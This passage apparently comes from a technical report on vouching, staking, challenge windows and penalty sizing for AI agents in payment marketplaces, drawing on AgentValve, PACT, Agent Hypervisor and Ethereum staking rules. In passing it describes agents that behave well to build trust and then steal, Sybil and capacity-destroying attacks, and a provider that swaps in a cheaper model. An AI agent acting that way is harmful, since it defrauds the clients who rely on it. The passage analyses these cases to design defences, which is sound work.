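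The positive result assumes that an attacker can't create links from honest agents to its own agents. In practice, an attacker can earn those links by doing a few jobs well, or buy an honest agent's account. The theorem also assumes a fixed graph, so it doesn't cover an agent that behaves well until it has enough trust to steal a large sum.

It also doesn't stop an agent from reducing the trust a rival receives. Suppose B vouches for another newcomer, D, up to 40, and D also has 30 through T. D can receive 70 of the client's trust and B only 40. If B withdraws its vouch, D drops to 30 and B outranks it without creating any false identities.

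### Putting a capacity limit on payments

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) builds a payment system around maximum flow. Before paying an agent, the client finds one or more paths of trust to it. In a single step, a smart contract checks that the paths have enough free capacity for the whole payment, sends the money and reserves that capacity. Two simultaneous payments therefore can't rely on the same capacity.

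The client's feedback then determines what happens to the reserved capacity. Good feedback frees it and creates a new direct link from the client to B, worth the amount of the payment. Neutral feedback only frees it. Bad feedback destroys it, so S's link to B shrinks and the next client has less to lose. If the client gives no feedback before a deadline, the contract treats that as neutral.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any moment, honest agents stand to lose no more to dishonest ones than the total capacity of the links from the honest group to the dishonest group. In their example, two honest agents each have a link with capacity 10 to an attacker, so the limit is 20 no matter how many identities the attacker adds.

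The AgentValve paper tested spending limits by adding up to 10,000 false identities to a network built from Ethereum transactions and to an artificial one. Policies that set limits by the number or value of good reviews exposed clients to 10,000 times the original loss. AgentValve's limit stayed the same, which follows from its design, so the test mainly confirms that the software does what the proof requires.

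The guarantee doesn't cap losses over time, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If B does an honest job for 40 and gets good feedback, the client's direct link adds another 40, and B could then take 80. Losses can also grow when cheating is discovered late. In the invoice example, the client found the overpayment only weeks later. If the deadline had already passed, the contract would have restored B's capacity, and B could have cheated again.

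Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, try to replace explicit vouches with ordinary payments. If the client regularly pays provider P, and another buyer pays both P and B, some of the client's trust reaches B through that buyer. An operator who controls B can have false buyers pay it as often as they like for little more than network fees, because the operator keeps the money. But to carry any of the client's trust to B, the false buyers must also pay P, and the operator doesn't get that money back.

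Three of the four authors work at Circle, the company that issues USDC, and the fourth worked there when the research was done. They used 66 million x402 payments, made between March and August 2026 and worth $6.1 million. The best-performing version of their method ranked first the provider that the buyer tried next for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost an attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that recommends what similar buyers use.

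Correctly predicting which provider a buyer will choose next doesn't show that the provider does good work, since buyers can all choose the same bad one. An attack would also cost little. Buyers in the data spent an average of about $37 each, so if the tested buyers were typical, misleading one of them would cost roughly $7. That is far more than the fraction of a cent it takes to alter a score on Base, but too little to protect a $12,000 payment.

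### What capacity limits cost honest newcomers

Under maximum flow, an agent with no vouches can receive no trust, however good it is. An agent with a single five-dollar vouch can take jobs worth at most five dollars from clients it hasn't worked for. This protects clients from false identities because the same limits apply to all strangers, including honest ones.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many payments such a system would refuse. Their Ethereum network had 1,055 agents and only 1,628 links. They tried 100 payments between random pairs of agents, each for at most about $12. For 44 of them, no combination of paths had enough capacity. AgentValve also limits the length and number of paths to reduce the computation needed for checking. It accepted 50 of the 100 payments with up to eight paths of up to ten links each, and 13 with a single path of at most two links.

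On an artificial network of 8,192 agents, the looser setting accepted every payment. But each agent had six outgoing links, compared with about 1.5 in the Ethereum data, and the links were spread evenly. In real networks, newcomers have the fewest links, so a denser network may help them less than the average suggests.

Attackers can make the shortage worse. A malicious buyer can pay an honest agent and leave good feedback to gain a link to it. The buyer can then route a second payment through that agent and leave bad feedback, which destroys capacity all along the path. If paths can have six links, each dollar the attacker has paid to honest agents can destroy up to five dollars of trust between them. Honest newcomers further along the path lose access as a result.

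Approving a payment may cost more than the payment itself on small jobs, which are the obvious way for a newcomer to begin. Zhang and colleagues estimate that approving a common payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents. The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent.

AgentValve lets a new provider join by paying a non-refundable fee for a link from a TrustRoot, one of a few agents assumed to be honest. The link has the same value as the fee, so $40 buys $40 of capacity, as long as the TrustRoot has room in its budget. A cheat that pays the fee and immediately steals $40 only breaks even, which also makes it less attractive to abandon a punished identity and start again. But an honest provider with a 10% margin has to complete $400 of work to recover the same fee, so the fee is a greater burden on honest providers than on cheats.

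Excluding unproven agents also limits what clients learn about them. Chard and colleagues simulated three ways of choosing whom to hire and measured how well the resulting ratings identified agents that always answered wrongly, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hiring at random scored 1.00, favouring agents in proportion to their ratings scored 0.94, and hiring only agents above a fixed rating and confidence level scored 0.07. The last method scored so low because excluded agents got no more work, so clients learned nothing more about them. A client that wants to find good newcomers has to give some of them work before it has much reason to trust them, and a small capacity limit at least fixes in advance how much it can lose in each trial.

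## When a vouch ends and the stake is released

S's vouch covers invoices that B accepts before 31 December. On 1 January the vouch is over, but S shouldn't get its $2,000 back that morning, because B may have misread an invoice on 30 December and the client has thirty days to report it. The vouch gives B access to work and puts S's money at risk, and these two effects can end on different dates. Sensible rules for the four ways a vouch can end would look roughly like this:

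| How the vouch ends | S's stake | B's extra access |
|---|---|---|
| The job or session closes | Stays locked until the challenge window closes | Ends with the job |
| The vouch reaches its end date | Stays locked until the window closes on the last job it covers | Ends for new jobs, but B can finish those it has |
| S withdraws the vouch | Stays locked for jobs B has already accepted | Ends for new jobs; unfinished jobs need their own rule |
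| A slash ends it | S forfeits some or all of it, and any remainder waits for other open claims | Ends at once |

Access can safely lapse by default, but a stake that lapsed as quickly would protect nobody. Vouch's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a credential system, also called Vouch, in which agents must keep renewing their permissions. An agent that crashes or goes silent loses its permissions without anyone revoking them.

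A slash may take only part of the stake. If S forfeits $500 and the vouch continues, S has to replace the money, or the next client gets $1,500 of protection from a vouch advertised at $2,000. B's access should end before anyone settles how much S owes. In Agent Hypervisor, a slash demotes the sponsored agent and quarantines it, for five minutes by default. But Microsoft says in its draft specification that the reference software doesn't yet enforce quarantine restrictions.

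### How long to hold the stake

If the vouching agent gets its stake back early, it loses nothing when misbehaviour surfaces later. A late release stops it from using that money to back anyone else in the meantime, so it will charge more for each vouch or give fewer of them.

The share of misbehaviour that escapes is the probability that detection takes longer than the challenge window:

share that escapes = P(T > W)

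Here T is the time from delivery until someone detects the misbehaviour and files a claim, and W is the length of the window. Suppose, for illustration, that the median of T is ten days, so half of B's mistakes are detected and claimed by then. If each remaining mistake has the same chance of being detected and claimed every day, the share that escapes is 2<sup>−W/m</sup>, where m is the median. A thirty-day window is three medians long, so one mistake in eight escapes.

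Discovery may instead slow down over time. A client might catch most mistakes when it reconciles its accounts and the rest only at an audit. The curve 1 ÷ (1 + W/m) models this with the same median but a longer tail. The table compares the two curves and shows how many one-day jobs S could back in a year by reusing a single stake.

| Challenge window | Escapes if the daily chance is constant | Escapes with a longer tail | Jobs one stake can back in a year |
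|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.7% | 99.6% | 350 |
| 7 days | 61.6% | 58.8% | 46 |
| 30 days | 12.5% | 25.0% | 12 |
| 90 days | 0.2% | 10.0% | 4 |
| 1 year | almost none | 2.7% | 1 |

The median alone isn't enough to decide how long the window should be. Extending the window from 30 days to 90 cuts the number of jobs S can back by two-thirds. If the chance of discovery is constant, the extension catches nearly all the mistakes a 30-day window misses, but with the longer tail, one mistake in ten still gets through.

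Both curves also assume that someone eventually notices every mistake. If a share u is never noticed, the share that escapes rises to u + (1 − u) × P(T > W), where T now describes only the mistakes that are noticed. If u is 20% and the rest have a constant daily chance of being noticed, 30% escape a thirty-day window, and at least 20% escape however long the window is.

Deliberate fraud is even harder to catch within the window, because an operator can choose a fraud that takes a long time to notice or wait until just before the client's busiest month. Detection delays measured on honest mistakes will therefore make the window look safer than it is.

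### When PACT releases the payment and the stake

PACT, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft on contracts between agents, releases the payment and the stake at different times. The IETF publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but anyone can submit a draft. Laxmikant Sharma, an independent author, submitted this one as an individual, experimental draft, and it is not an adopted standard. The current version is dated 4 September 2026 and expires on 8 March 2027. A validator checks its data formats and worked figures, but Sharma knows of no buyers, sellers or settlement services that use the protocol to exchange messages.

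PACT has no third-party voucher. The seller, the agent that does the work, stakes its own money. The same release rule would suit a voucher's stake, though, because both depend on when misbehaviour can still come to light.

Once the buyer and seller have both signed, the contract moves from "proposed" to "funded". A facilitator holds the buyer's payment and the seller's stake and applies the agreed rules, but may not judge the work. When the seller delivers, the contract becomes "delivered", and a separate verifier runs a test that both sides fixed in advance. What follows depends on the result:

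- If the work passes, the contract enters "releasing". The facilitator pays the seller but keeps the stake until the challenge window has closed and every subcontract is final. The contract is then "final" and the stake goes back.
- If the work fails, the contract is "disputed". The facilitator compensates the buyer under the agreed rules, returns whatever is left of the stake and marks the contract "settled".
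- If the deadline passes with no valid delivery, the contract is "abandoned" and the buyer gets its payment back. The seller can also lose some of its stake.

In the draft's worked contract, the price is 180.00 USDC, the stake is 18.00 USDC and the window is 3,600 seconds. If the facilitator records the sample verdict at its timestamp, 09:14:22 on 10 November 2026, the seller can collect the 180.00 immediately and, assuming it has no subcontracts, gets its stake back after 10:14:22. If another party proves at 09:50 that the work was bad, the buyer recovers only the 18.00 stake, because the payment has already gone to the seller. If the proof comes at 10:30, the buyer can't recover anything through the contract.

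PACT also allows a mode in which the facilitator holds the payment until the window closes. The buyer in this example could then recover the full 180.00 at 09:50, but an honest seller would wait a little longer for its money. That delay seems a small drawback for the added protection when the window is one hour, but a small operator might not be able to wait thirty days.

An hour leaves very little time for later complaints. By the draft's calculation, a stake of this size deters cheating only if someone detects, proves and gets a ruling on about 91% of cheating within that hour. If an open case has the same chance of being resolved in each minute, half of all cases would have to be resolved within about 17 minutes.

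The worked contract avoids this problem by having the verifier check every delivery before payment. This works for faults the test covers, but in the invoice example the check was C's approval, and C approved the wrong figure. With a one-hour window, B would have recovered its stake weeks before the client noticed the overpayment.

### Waiting for subcontracts to finish

When A hires B to read the invoice, A's own contract with the client depends on B's work. If A got its stake back while B's contract was still open, nothing would remain to cover a failure in B's work that surfaced later. PACT therefore doesn't let a contract become final until every contract beneath it has, so B's must become final before A's.

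Before accepting a subcontract, the facilitator checks that it will finish in time:

subcontract's deadline + its challenge window + its maximum dispute time < main contract's deadline + its challenge window

The worked contract has a deadline of midnight at the start of 14 November, so the right-hand side comes to 01:00 that day. If the subcontract has the same one-hour window and one-day dispute limit, its deadline must fall before midnight at the start of 13 November, a day earlier. Each further layer moves the deadline another day earlier. In a chain of eight contracts, the agent at the bottom would have to deliver more than a week before the agent at the top. Allowing thirty days for disputes would make even one layer of subcontracting impractical for most jobs.

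The formula assumes that the main contract's window runs from its deadline, but under PACT's default mode the window opens when the facilitator records the verdict. In the worked contract, the verdict comes nearly four days before the deadline, so A's window could close on 10 November while B's work was still in dispute. The facilitator would keep holding A's stake until the dispute ended, but would have to reject a new challenge from the client because A's window had closed. Keeping A's window open until every subcontract is final would fix this.

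### Withdrawal delays on blockchains

Proof-of-stake blockchains have the same problem with validators, the participants that stake coins. A validator could misbehave and then withdraw its coins before anyone penalised it. DL News gives this as one reason for Ethereum's exit delay. Another is that a sudden drop in the number of validators would make the network easier to attack.

An Ethereum validator that wants to withdraw its stake first joins an exit queue, where it stays active and keeps earning. The network lets out at most 256 ETH every 6.4 minutes, or about 57,600 ETH a day. After leaving the queue, the validator waits about 27 more hours. Finally, an automatic sweep goes through the accounts in order and pays out what is due.

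The total wait varies a lot. On 9 August 2026, *Ethereum Validator Queue*, a tracker run by hanniabu.eth, showed an empty exit queue and a sweep delay of 7.8 days, which makes a total wait of about nine days. Figment's *Ethereum’s Exit Queue Hits Record High* puts the record wait in the exit queue alone at about 45 days.

The validator can no longer be penalised during much of this wait. Ethereum's guide *Staking withdrawals* explains that a validator's coins are no longer at stake once its account becomes withdrawable, and the sweep comes after that. If the queue is empty, the coins stay exposed for only about 27 hours after the exit. That is usually long enough on Ethereum, where two conflicting signatures prove the offence, but it would be far too short to establish that an agent had misread an invoice.

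EigenLayer's withdrawal delay works more like a challenge window. EigenLayer is a "restaking" protocol, which lets people back other services with coins already staked on Ethereum. When it introduced slashing in April 2025, it set the delay at 14 days, during which it could still slash the departing stake for earlier misbehaviour. With a ten-day median, a 14-day window would still miss about 40% of B's mistakes on either of the curves above.

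When many validators try to leave Ethereum together, the queue grows and their coins stay exposed for longer. Vouching systems could usefully copy this. If B's vouchers all hear the same rumour and rush to withdraw, a fixed delay would free all their stakes on the same day. A limit on how much can leave at once would keep some of the money in place.

The limit can vary from hour to hour. *Adding flexibility to Ethereum's exit queue* discusses a proposal to allow up to 50,400 validator exits in any two-week period, with no fixed limit on each short interval. Validators could leave quickly after a quiet spell, and the two-week total would still prevent a mass exit. In vouching, however, a queue also traps vouchers who have nothing to do with the trouble.

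### When an Agent Hypervisor session closes

Agent Hypervisor sessions last up to an hour by default and can be set to run for up to seven days. When a session closes, it finishes the operations already under way and then becomes a read-only archive. The session rules in Microsoft's draft specification don't settle when the sponsor gets back the part of its score it bonded.

Each agent's ring and effective score are part of its participant record for that session, so the standing B borrowed from S probably ends with the session, and B would need a new vouch for the next one. If S's bond also ended then, S would not be liable for mistakes that surfaced after an hour, which would be nearly all of them given the ten-day median.

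A platform can partly make up for this by penalising S later, as long as S remains on the platform. Microsoft's description of version 2.0.0 includes a permanent liability ledger, which the platform consults when deciding whether to admit an agent, and a way to report a slash to a separate reputation system. If the client complained three weeks later, the platform could record the failure against S and admit it less readily in future. This wouldn't work with money, because once S has withdrawn $2,000 it has no reason to send it back.

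### A voucher that sees trouble coming

On Monday, B accepts the client's invoice. On Tuesday, S's operator learns that B has misread two invoices for other clients, and S withdraws its vouch. On Wednesday, B misreads the client's invoice. If S can take its stake back on Tuesday, the client is unprotected when B makes the mistake. S's vouch is valuable mainly because S knows B, and S would be using that knowledge to escape the loss.

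In AgentVouch, a dispute affects only the vouchers that are backing the author when it opens. Unless some other rule holds back the money, a voucher that withdraws the day before keeps its stake, even if it was backing the author when the buyer bought the skill.

Insurers have long distinguished these two approaches. A "claims-made" policy pays only for claims that arrive while the policy is running, or during an agreed extension. An "occurrence" policy pays for events that happened during the policy period, even if the claim arrives years later. A vouch that worked like an occurrence policy would keep S liable, even after the vouch ended, for whatever B did while it stood.

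B accepted the invoice job before S withdrew the vouch but made the mistake afterwards, so S's liability depends on which date counts. If it is the date of the mistake, S owes nothing, even though the client hired B because of the vouch. If it is the date B accepted the job, S is still liable. The second rule protects the client better and is easier to check, since a platform or smart contract can record the time of acceptance. The sample vouch already uses this rule for its end date, and withdrawal could follow it too.

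The other common answer is a notice period. S might have to announce its withdrawal seven days ahead, which gives clients time to find another reader. But if the vouch keeps covering new jobs during that week, S has to back work by an agent it already distrusts. B's operator also has less to lose by cheating when it knows its access is about to end. It seems better to stop new jobs as soon as S gives notice, tell B's current clients, and keep the stake locked for the jobs B has already accepted.

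S then still has a good reason to speak up, because withdrawing limits any further exposure even though it doesn't remove what S already has. A system that penalised withdrawal itself would push S to stay silent and hope that nobody noticed B's mistakes. Reducing S's penalty when its warning helps a client stop a payment would encourage S to give warnings, though it might also raise false alarms to get the reduction.

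### An agent left stranded in the middle of a job

Withdrawal can also harm an agent that has done nothing wrong. If the sponsor in the Agent Hypervisor example withdraws halfway through a job, the newcomer falls back below the 0.60 threshold, and Microsoft's draft specification recommends demoting it to the sandbox, where it loses its network and file access. Its limit also drops from 20 requests a second to five. It may be unable to finish the job or even save its work.

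If a sponsor withdraws during a job, the system could let the newcomer keep its access until the job ends. This is reasonable if the sponsor is leaving for ordinary reasons, such as needing its score for another agent. It also stops a sponsor from demanding a larger fee mid-job by threatening to withdraw. But the access needs a time limit, or the newcomer could stretch out the job to keep it.

If the sponsor has withdrawn because it suspects theft, letting the newcomer carry on is the worst choice. Agent Hypervisor could instead use its existing procedure for stopping an agent in an emergency. This procedure hands the agent's unfinished steps to a substitute, if one is registered, and marks the steps for undoing if the handover fails. The substitute would need enough trust of its own, because the sponsor's vouch covers only the newcomer.

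The draft specification limits an action's undo window to one day, and some actions can't be undone at all. For example, removing B's access won't recover $12,000 that A has already sent to the supplier.

### Harm that appears a year later

An auditor might find the overpayment twelve months after B misread the invoice, or a malicious skill might sit unused for a year before it steals a password. Holding every stake for a year would cover more of these cases, but S could then back only about one job a year with the same money.

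A compromise is to release the stake in stages. S could get $1,600 back after thirty days and the other $400 after a year. On the longer-tailed curve, a thirty-day lock on the full $2,000 would cost S an average of $1,500 for each act of misbehaviour. Holding back $400 for the year raises that to about $1,589, but it more than triples the money S has tied up over time, from 60,000 to 194,000 dollar-days (dollars multiplied by days locked). That isn't worth it for reading invoices, but it could make sense for software with access to passwords, where a patient attacker would wait out a thirty-day window.

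The client can also pursue claims beyond the stake. PACT caps what the facilitator can take from a seller under a contract and leaves any further claim to the courts or other remedies. A court can hear a case long after S gets its stake back, if the client can find S's or B's operator.

Any late claim also needs surviving evidence. Microsoft's draft specification keeps detailed records of agents' actions for 180 days by default, although the documentation for its package describes the default as keeping everything. Under the 180-day setting, only the records' digital fingerprints and saved summaries of who was liable for what would remain after a year. A fingerprint can confirm that a saved copy of a record is genuine, but nobody can work out from it which figure B sent to A.

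## How large a penalty must be to deter misbehaviour

S stakes $2,000 in the sample vouch, but nothing so far shows that this or any other amount would keep an agent honest. The amount needed depends on what the operator could gain from misbehaviour, how likely a penalty is, and what else the operator would lose. It is easiest to work out for an agent that stakes its own money, which leaves aside the question of how much of the loss a voucher should carry.

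### Gain, detection and penalty

The usual starting point is the economics of crime. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats the size of the punishment and the probability of conviction as public choices, with the probability depending partly on spending on police and courts. A would-be offender compares both with the gain from the offence.

Suppose an operator gains g by cheating, and q is the probability that someone detects the cheating, proves it and imposes the penalty. If the operator keeps the gain either way, it makes g for certain and pays the penalty with probability q. Cheating doesn't pay on average if

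q × penalty ≥ g, so penalty ≥ g ÷ q

If detection also takes the gain away, the operator keeps g only with probability 1 − q, and the condition becomes

q × penalty ≥ (1 − q) × g, so penalty ≥ g × (1 − q) ÷ q

If g is $100 and q is 0.5, the penalty must be at least $200 in the first case and $100 in the second. The two minimums always differ by g, because taking back the gain is itself a penalty of g.

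| Probability of a penalty (q) | Penalty needed for a $100 gain the operator keeps | Penalty needed if detection takes the gain away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.35 | $286 | $186 |
| 0.50 | $200 | $100 |
| 0.90 | $111 | $11 |
| 1.00 | $100 | $0 |

Recovering the gain from misbehaviour adds little deterrence when detection is rare but a great deal when detection is likely. A client can often withhold a fee that is still in escrow, but money that has reached a dishonest supplier usually cannot be recovered.

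q is easy to overestimate because a mistake must be noticed, reported in time and successfully claimed against before it is penalised. With the thirty-day window and the detection delays assumed earlier, clients notice and report about 70% of B's mistakes in time. If half of those claims succeed, q is 0.35. Suppose B's operator has agreed to misread the invoice in exchange for half of the $10,800 overpayment. Deterring that would take a stake of about $15,400 ($5,400 / 0.35), on a job that might pay two dollars. Wrongful penalties raise the required stake further, because if honest agents are sometimes penalised too, only the additional risk from cheating deters it.

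Becker's framework suggests saving money by checking less often and punishing more heavily. This works less well with stakes than with fines, because even an honest agent has to lock up its stake, whereas an honest person never pays a fine. If checking less often lowers q from 0.5 to 0.25, the stake needed for a $100 gain rises from $200 to $400. If an operator's capital costs 5% a year, locking up the extra $200 for thirty days costs 82 cents, so reducing the checks is worthwhile only if it saves more than that on each job.

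### Sizing the stake in PACT

PACT, the IETF draft for contracts between agents, requires a facilitator to apply the deterrence condition before accepting a contract. The draft addresses the case of a seller that takes the payment without doing the work.

Such a seller saves the cost of the work. It keeps the payment with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it loses both its stake and whatever part of the payment the facilitator still holds. The facilitator can't observe the seller's costs, so the draft assumes the worst case, in which the work would have cost as much as the price. This gives

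stake ≥ price × (1 − q) ÷ q + early payment

The first term is the condition for a gain the seller loses if caught, where the gain is the price. Early payment is anything the seller receives before the verifier's verdict. The contract can't take this money back, so the stake has to rise by the same amount.

In the draft's worked contract, the price is 180 USDC and the stake is 18 USDC, a tenth of the price. The seller would need to stake 180 USDC if q is 0.5 and 20 USDC if q is 0.9, so 18 is too little in both cases. If the verifier is certain to check every delivery before payment, q is 1 and the required stake falls to zero, because a seller that does no work never gets paid. The 18 USDC then serves only to compensate the buyer. If the buyer paid half the price in advance, the required stake at a q of 0.9 would rise from 20 to 110 USDC.

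The draft sets q, the probability of detection, to 1 "by construction" when every delivery is verified. This assumes that the verifier catches every bad delivery. If it misses one in ten, q is 0.9.

By the draft's estimates, checking every delivery makes sense only when a check costs a small fraction of 1% of the price. At around 1%, checking a random sample is cheaper, but the stake needed to keep fraud rare approaches the price. Above about 10%, no stake that a seller would reasonably post makes it worthwhile for outsiders to look for fraud. When the parties use sampling, the buyer commits to a secret number before delivery. That number and the delivery together determine which contracts are checked, so neither side can steer the choice.

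The rule covers a seller that skips the work, but not one that makes money elsewhere by doing the work dishonestly. If B charges two dollars and q is 0.5, PACT requires a stake of two dollars. B's operator stands to make $5,400 from the supplier, and deterring that would take a stake of roughly $10,800. The draft's formula starts from the price, although its discussion of sellers that deliver nothing acknowledges a reason to size stakes by harm rather than as a percentage of the price.

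### The value of future business

An agent caught cheating may also lose its future clients. If that business is worth V to the operator, the total loss on detection is the penalty plus V, and the conditions become

penalty ≥ g ÷ q − V, if the operator keeps the gain

penalty ≥ g × (1 − q) ÷ q − V, if detection takes it away

With g at $100, q at 0.5 and V at $150, the stake needed in the first case drops from $200 to $50, and in the second case the operator needs no stake.

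V counts only profit beyond what the operator could earn elsewhere. An agent that handles a million dollars of business a year at cost loses no profit if it is thrown out. Strong price competition between agents therefore makes reputation a weaker deterrent, though it helps clients in other ways.

Clients also trust an agent with more money as its reputation grows. Gatta and colleagues model an agent that chooses in each period between honest work and theft. Its reputation and the length of its record determine how much money it handles. An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar it handles. A thief takes a share θ of the money, loses its stake, pays to re-enter the market and starts again with almost no reputation. The agent values a dollar earned in the next period at a fraction β of a dollar earned now.

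In the limit where reputation changes very slowly, and with no stake, a better reputation makes theft more tempting if

θ > f ÷ (1 − β)

The right-hand side is the value of earning the fee on the same dollar forever. In most of their numerical examples, the thief takes 70 cents of each dollar and the honest fee is 6 cents. With β at 0.95, the fees are worth $1.20 per dollar handled, so a good reputation keeps the agent honest. With β at 0.9, they are worth 60 cents, and each improvement in reputation makes theft more attractive.

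With their other figures for re-entry, the formula for the second case describes an agent that stays honest until it handles about 45% of the largest volume the market could give it, and then steals. Until then, a client checking its record would see nothing wrong. If locking up a stake costs 3% of its value per period, a stake of about 8% of the volume would remove the temptation to steal at every level. The stake can be far smaller than the 70% the agent could take because the loss of fees provides most of the deterrent.

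In the model, the agent loses its stake and its reputation after every theft, which amounts to setting q to 1. This assumption is optimistic. If victims proved only half of the thefts, 8% would be much too low.

Deterrence also depends on how much of an agent's reputation survives misconduct. Gatta and colleagues compare a thief that must start again with one that keeps its identity and takes a bad review. Theft is generally more attractive in the second case, since one bad review has little effect on a long record. AgentMesh's scoring has this weakness, as one failure barely lowers a perfect score.

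In the model, larger stakes also make honest work less profitable, so an agent that remains honest puts less effort into quality. If money is expensive to lock up, a larger stake can increase the temptation to steal for an agent that handles large volumes, though in the limiting case it never makes an honest agent steal. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a protocol should set the smallest stake that prevents theft.

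### Probation after a failure

Expelling an agent for failing a check is harsh when honest agents also fail some checks. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) studies a milder penalty in networks where independent providers supply hardware for services such as storage or wireless coverage. The incentives carry over fairly directly to agents. In each period, every provider passes or fails an audit. A provider that fails loses some or all of its stake and drops to the lowest of several probation tiers, where it earns less. It must pass a set number of audits in a row to return to good standing.

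Honest providers sometimes fail through bad luck, so the relevant quantity is the detection gap, the amount by which cheating raises the chance of failing. Suppose cheating saves 10 and raises that chance from 5% to 55%. The gap is 0.5, and the loss from failing must be at least 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20. Qazi's main condition applies this to every kind of cheating in every circumstance:

slashed stake + discounted loss of standing ≥ the largest value of (gain ÷ detection gap)

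If a profitable form of cheating doesn't raise the chance of failing a check, no stake or loss of standing based on pass-or-fail results can deter it. Qazi expects this to be a particular problem where auditors sample the output of AI models. A provider can substitute a cheaper model, and the required penalty grows without limit as that model's output becomes harder to tell from the promised model's.

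The loss of standing is smallest for a provider at the bottom. It can't fall further, so if it fails, it loses only the next promotion. If all the probation tiers pay the same, a longer probation makes this loss even smaller. With a discount factor of 0.95, a 5% failure rate for honest providers and a pay gap of 10 between probation and good standing, the loss of standing at the bottom is worth 10 with one tier, 8.1 with three and 6.6 with five. Pay should therefore jump after the first pass. Qazi shows that a single probation tier is enough to achieve the lowest cost, unless an outside rule limits what probation can pay.

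Reputation can replace a stake, but only if someone pays honest agents well above the cost of their work. In one of Qazi's examples, honest work costs the provider 10 per period, its equipment would earn 2 in another use, the required loss is 20 and no provider can stake more than 10. Pay then has to be 13.5 on probation, to keep honest providers from leaving, and about 24 in good standing. Auditing half as often doubles the required loss to 40, which by the same formulas raises pay in good standing to about 45.

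Qazi's results are theoretical. The paper assumes that auditors report truthfully and that operators replace a slashed stake immediately, but a small operator might not have the money to do so.

### When a new identity is cheap

Expulsion and probation both lose their force if the operator can return under another name. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, call this "whitewashing". What the operator then loses is no longer V. It is

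V − value of starting again + cost of a new identity

In the earlier example, V was $150 and a $50 stake was enough. If a new identity costs five cents and could attract business worth $120, the operator loses only about $30 by abandoning its old one, so the stake has to rise to about $170. If clients treat newcomers the same as established agents, the operator loses only the five cents it spends on a new identity, and the stake has to provide the rest of the deterrence.

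*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed what a community can do about this. In its model, members meet in random pairs each period and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both defect, they get nothing. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each period, a fixed fraction of the members leaves and newcomers replace them.

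If nobody can change names, a simple rule sustains full cooperation. Everyone cooperates, except against someone who broke the rule in the previous period. A defector gains 1 immediately, but in the next period it has to cooperate while its partner defects, so it gets −1 instead of 1. This loss of 2 is enough to deter defection as long as a member has at least an even chance of still being there then.

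Free name changes break this rule, because a defector can return as a newcomer and its next partner will cooperate. The community can restore the deterrent by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means they must accept defection from established members before anyone treats them well. Anyone who cheats and changes names has to go through this again.

Dues fall on honest newcomers too, and part of what they lose benefits nobody. When an established member exploits a newcomer, their combined payoff is 1, compared with 2 if both had cooperated. The community could instead trust newcomers until anyone defects and then stop cooperating entirely, but a single malicious member or honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that if such mistakes happen at a small but steady rate, no stable arrangement in a large community can do much better than imposing dues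 on newcomers.

An agent without a record may face low pay, small jobs and large stakes. Removing these burdens would also remove the penalty for abandoning an old identity. Vouching only partly avoids them, because someone else must take them on for the newcomers it trusts. This helps only if good newcomers find vouchers more easily than bad ones do.

An entry fee is another kind of dues. It lets clients trust newcomers at once, but keeps out those who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also propose giving each person a single identifier for each community, which can't be replaced and isn't connected to the person's real name. Makridis (2026) takes up a similar idea for online discussion in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator and cover all of its agents, since one operator can start a thousand agents.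 Someone would also have to confirm that each operator gets only one identifier, which is hard on a network designed to work without a central authority.

Qazi's framework has the same weak point and handles it by also requiring that re-entering cost at least as much as escaping probation is worth. In the worked example, escaping is worth 10 and a new provider has to stake 10, so the condition just holds. With half as many audits, escaping is worth 30. If a new identity is free, the network would have to keep the old stake locked for at least 15 periods to make up the difference. The condition also requires each piece of hardware to have only one identity, but software has no equivalent of a serial number.

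### Larger penalties when many agents fail together

The conditions so far set each agent's penalty without regard to what happens to the others. Ethereum's rules don't. A validator that signs two conflicting versions of the ledger first loses a small fixed part of its stake, which since an upgrade in May 2025 has been 1/4,096. About 18 days later it pays a correlation penalty:

stake × 3 × share of all staked coins slashed within the surrounding 36 days

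The penalty can't exceed the stake. A validator with 32 ETH loses about 0.1 ETH if 0.1% of all staked coins are slashed in the same period, 9.6 ETH if 10% are, and everything if a third are. The penalty grows with the share slashed because an isolated double signature is usually a configuration mistake, while conflicting signatures from a third of the validators could break the ledger. This scaling also discourages operators from all relying on the same software or hosting company.

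If applied to agents, the rule would penalise operators for using the same model as many others. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 invoice-reading agents with equal stakes, and 400 of them run on one model. If an update made all 400 misread decimal points, each would lose its whole stake under Ethereum's formula. An agent on a model that nobody else uses would lose 0.3% of its stake for the same mistake.

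There is a reasonable case for larger penalties when failures happen together. Such failures do more damage than the same number spread over a year, because clients can't easily switch to a sound reader and all the claims arrive at once. An operator that picks the most popular model adds to this risk without paying for it. Shared models also lower the probability of detection, q, because a checker that runs on the same model as B might well repeat B's error, and a lower q calls for a larger penalty.

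But the deterrence condition can also support a smaller penalty, because a bad update brings the operator no gain and someone is very likely to notice when 400 agents make the same mistake in one week. The operator also can't see how many others use the model and doesn't control when the provider changes it, while the provider pays no penalty.

The rule could also do harm. Each successful claim would raise the penalty for every other operator using the same model, so hundreds of operators would share an interest in keeping clients from making claims. An attacker who found an invoice layout that fooled one model could use it to destroy competitors' stakes. And the most popular model may be popular because it makes the fewest errors, in which case pushing operators towards other models would increase the total number of errors.

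Requiring a larger stake in advance from agents on a heavily used model seems better than Ethereum's rule. It would still encourage operators to use different models, and they would know the cost before choosing one. Ethereum's rule makes more sense when one operator runs many agents, because that operator can see how many it runs and could organise a theft across all of them.

### Whether the agent responds to the penalty

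In all of these calculations, whoever decides whether to cheat also bears the loss. With AI agents, the operator owns the stake, but a language model makes that decision. A penalty can work by changing what the operator does, or what the model does when it knows about the penalty.

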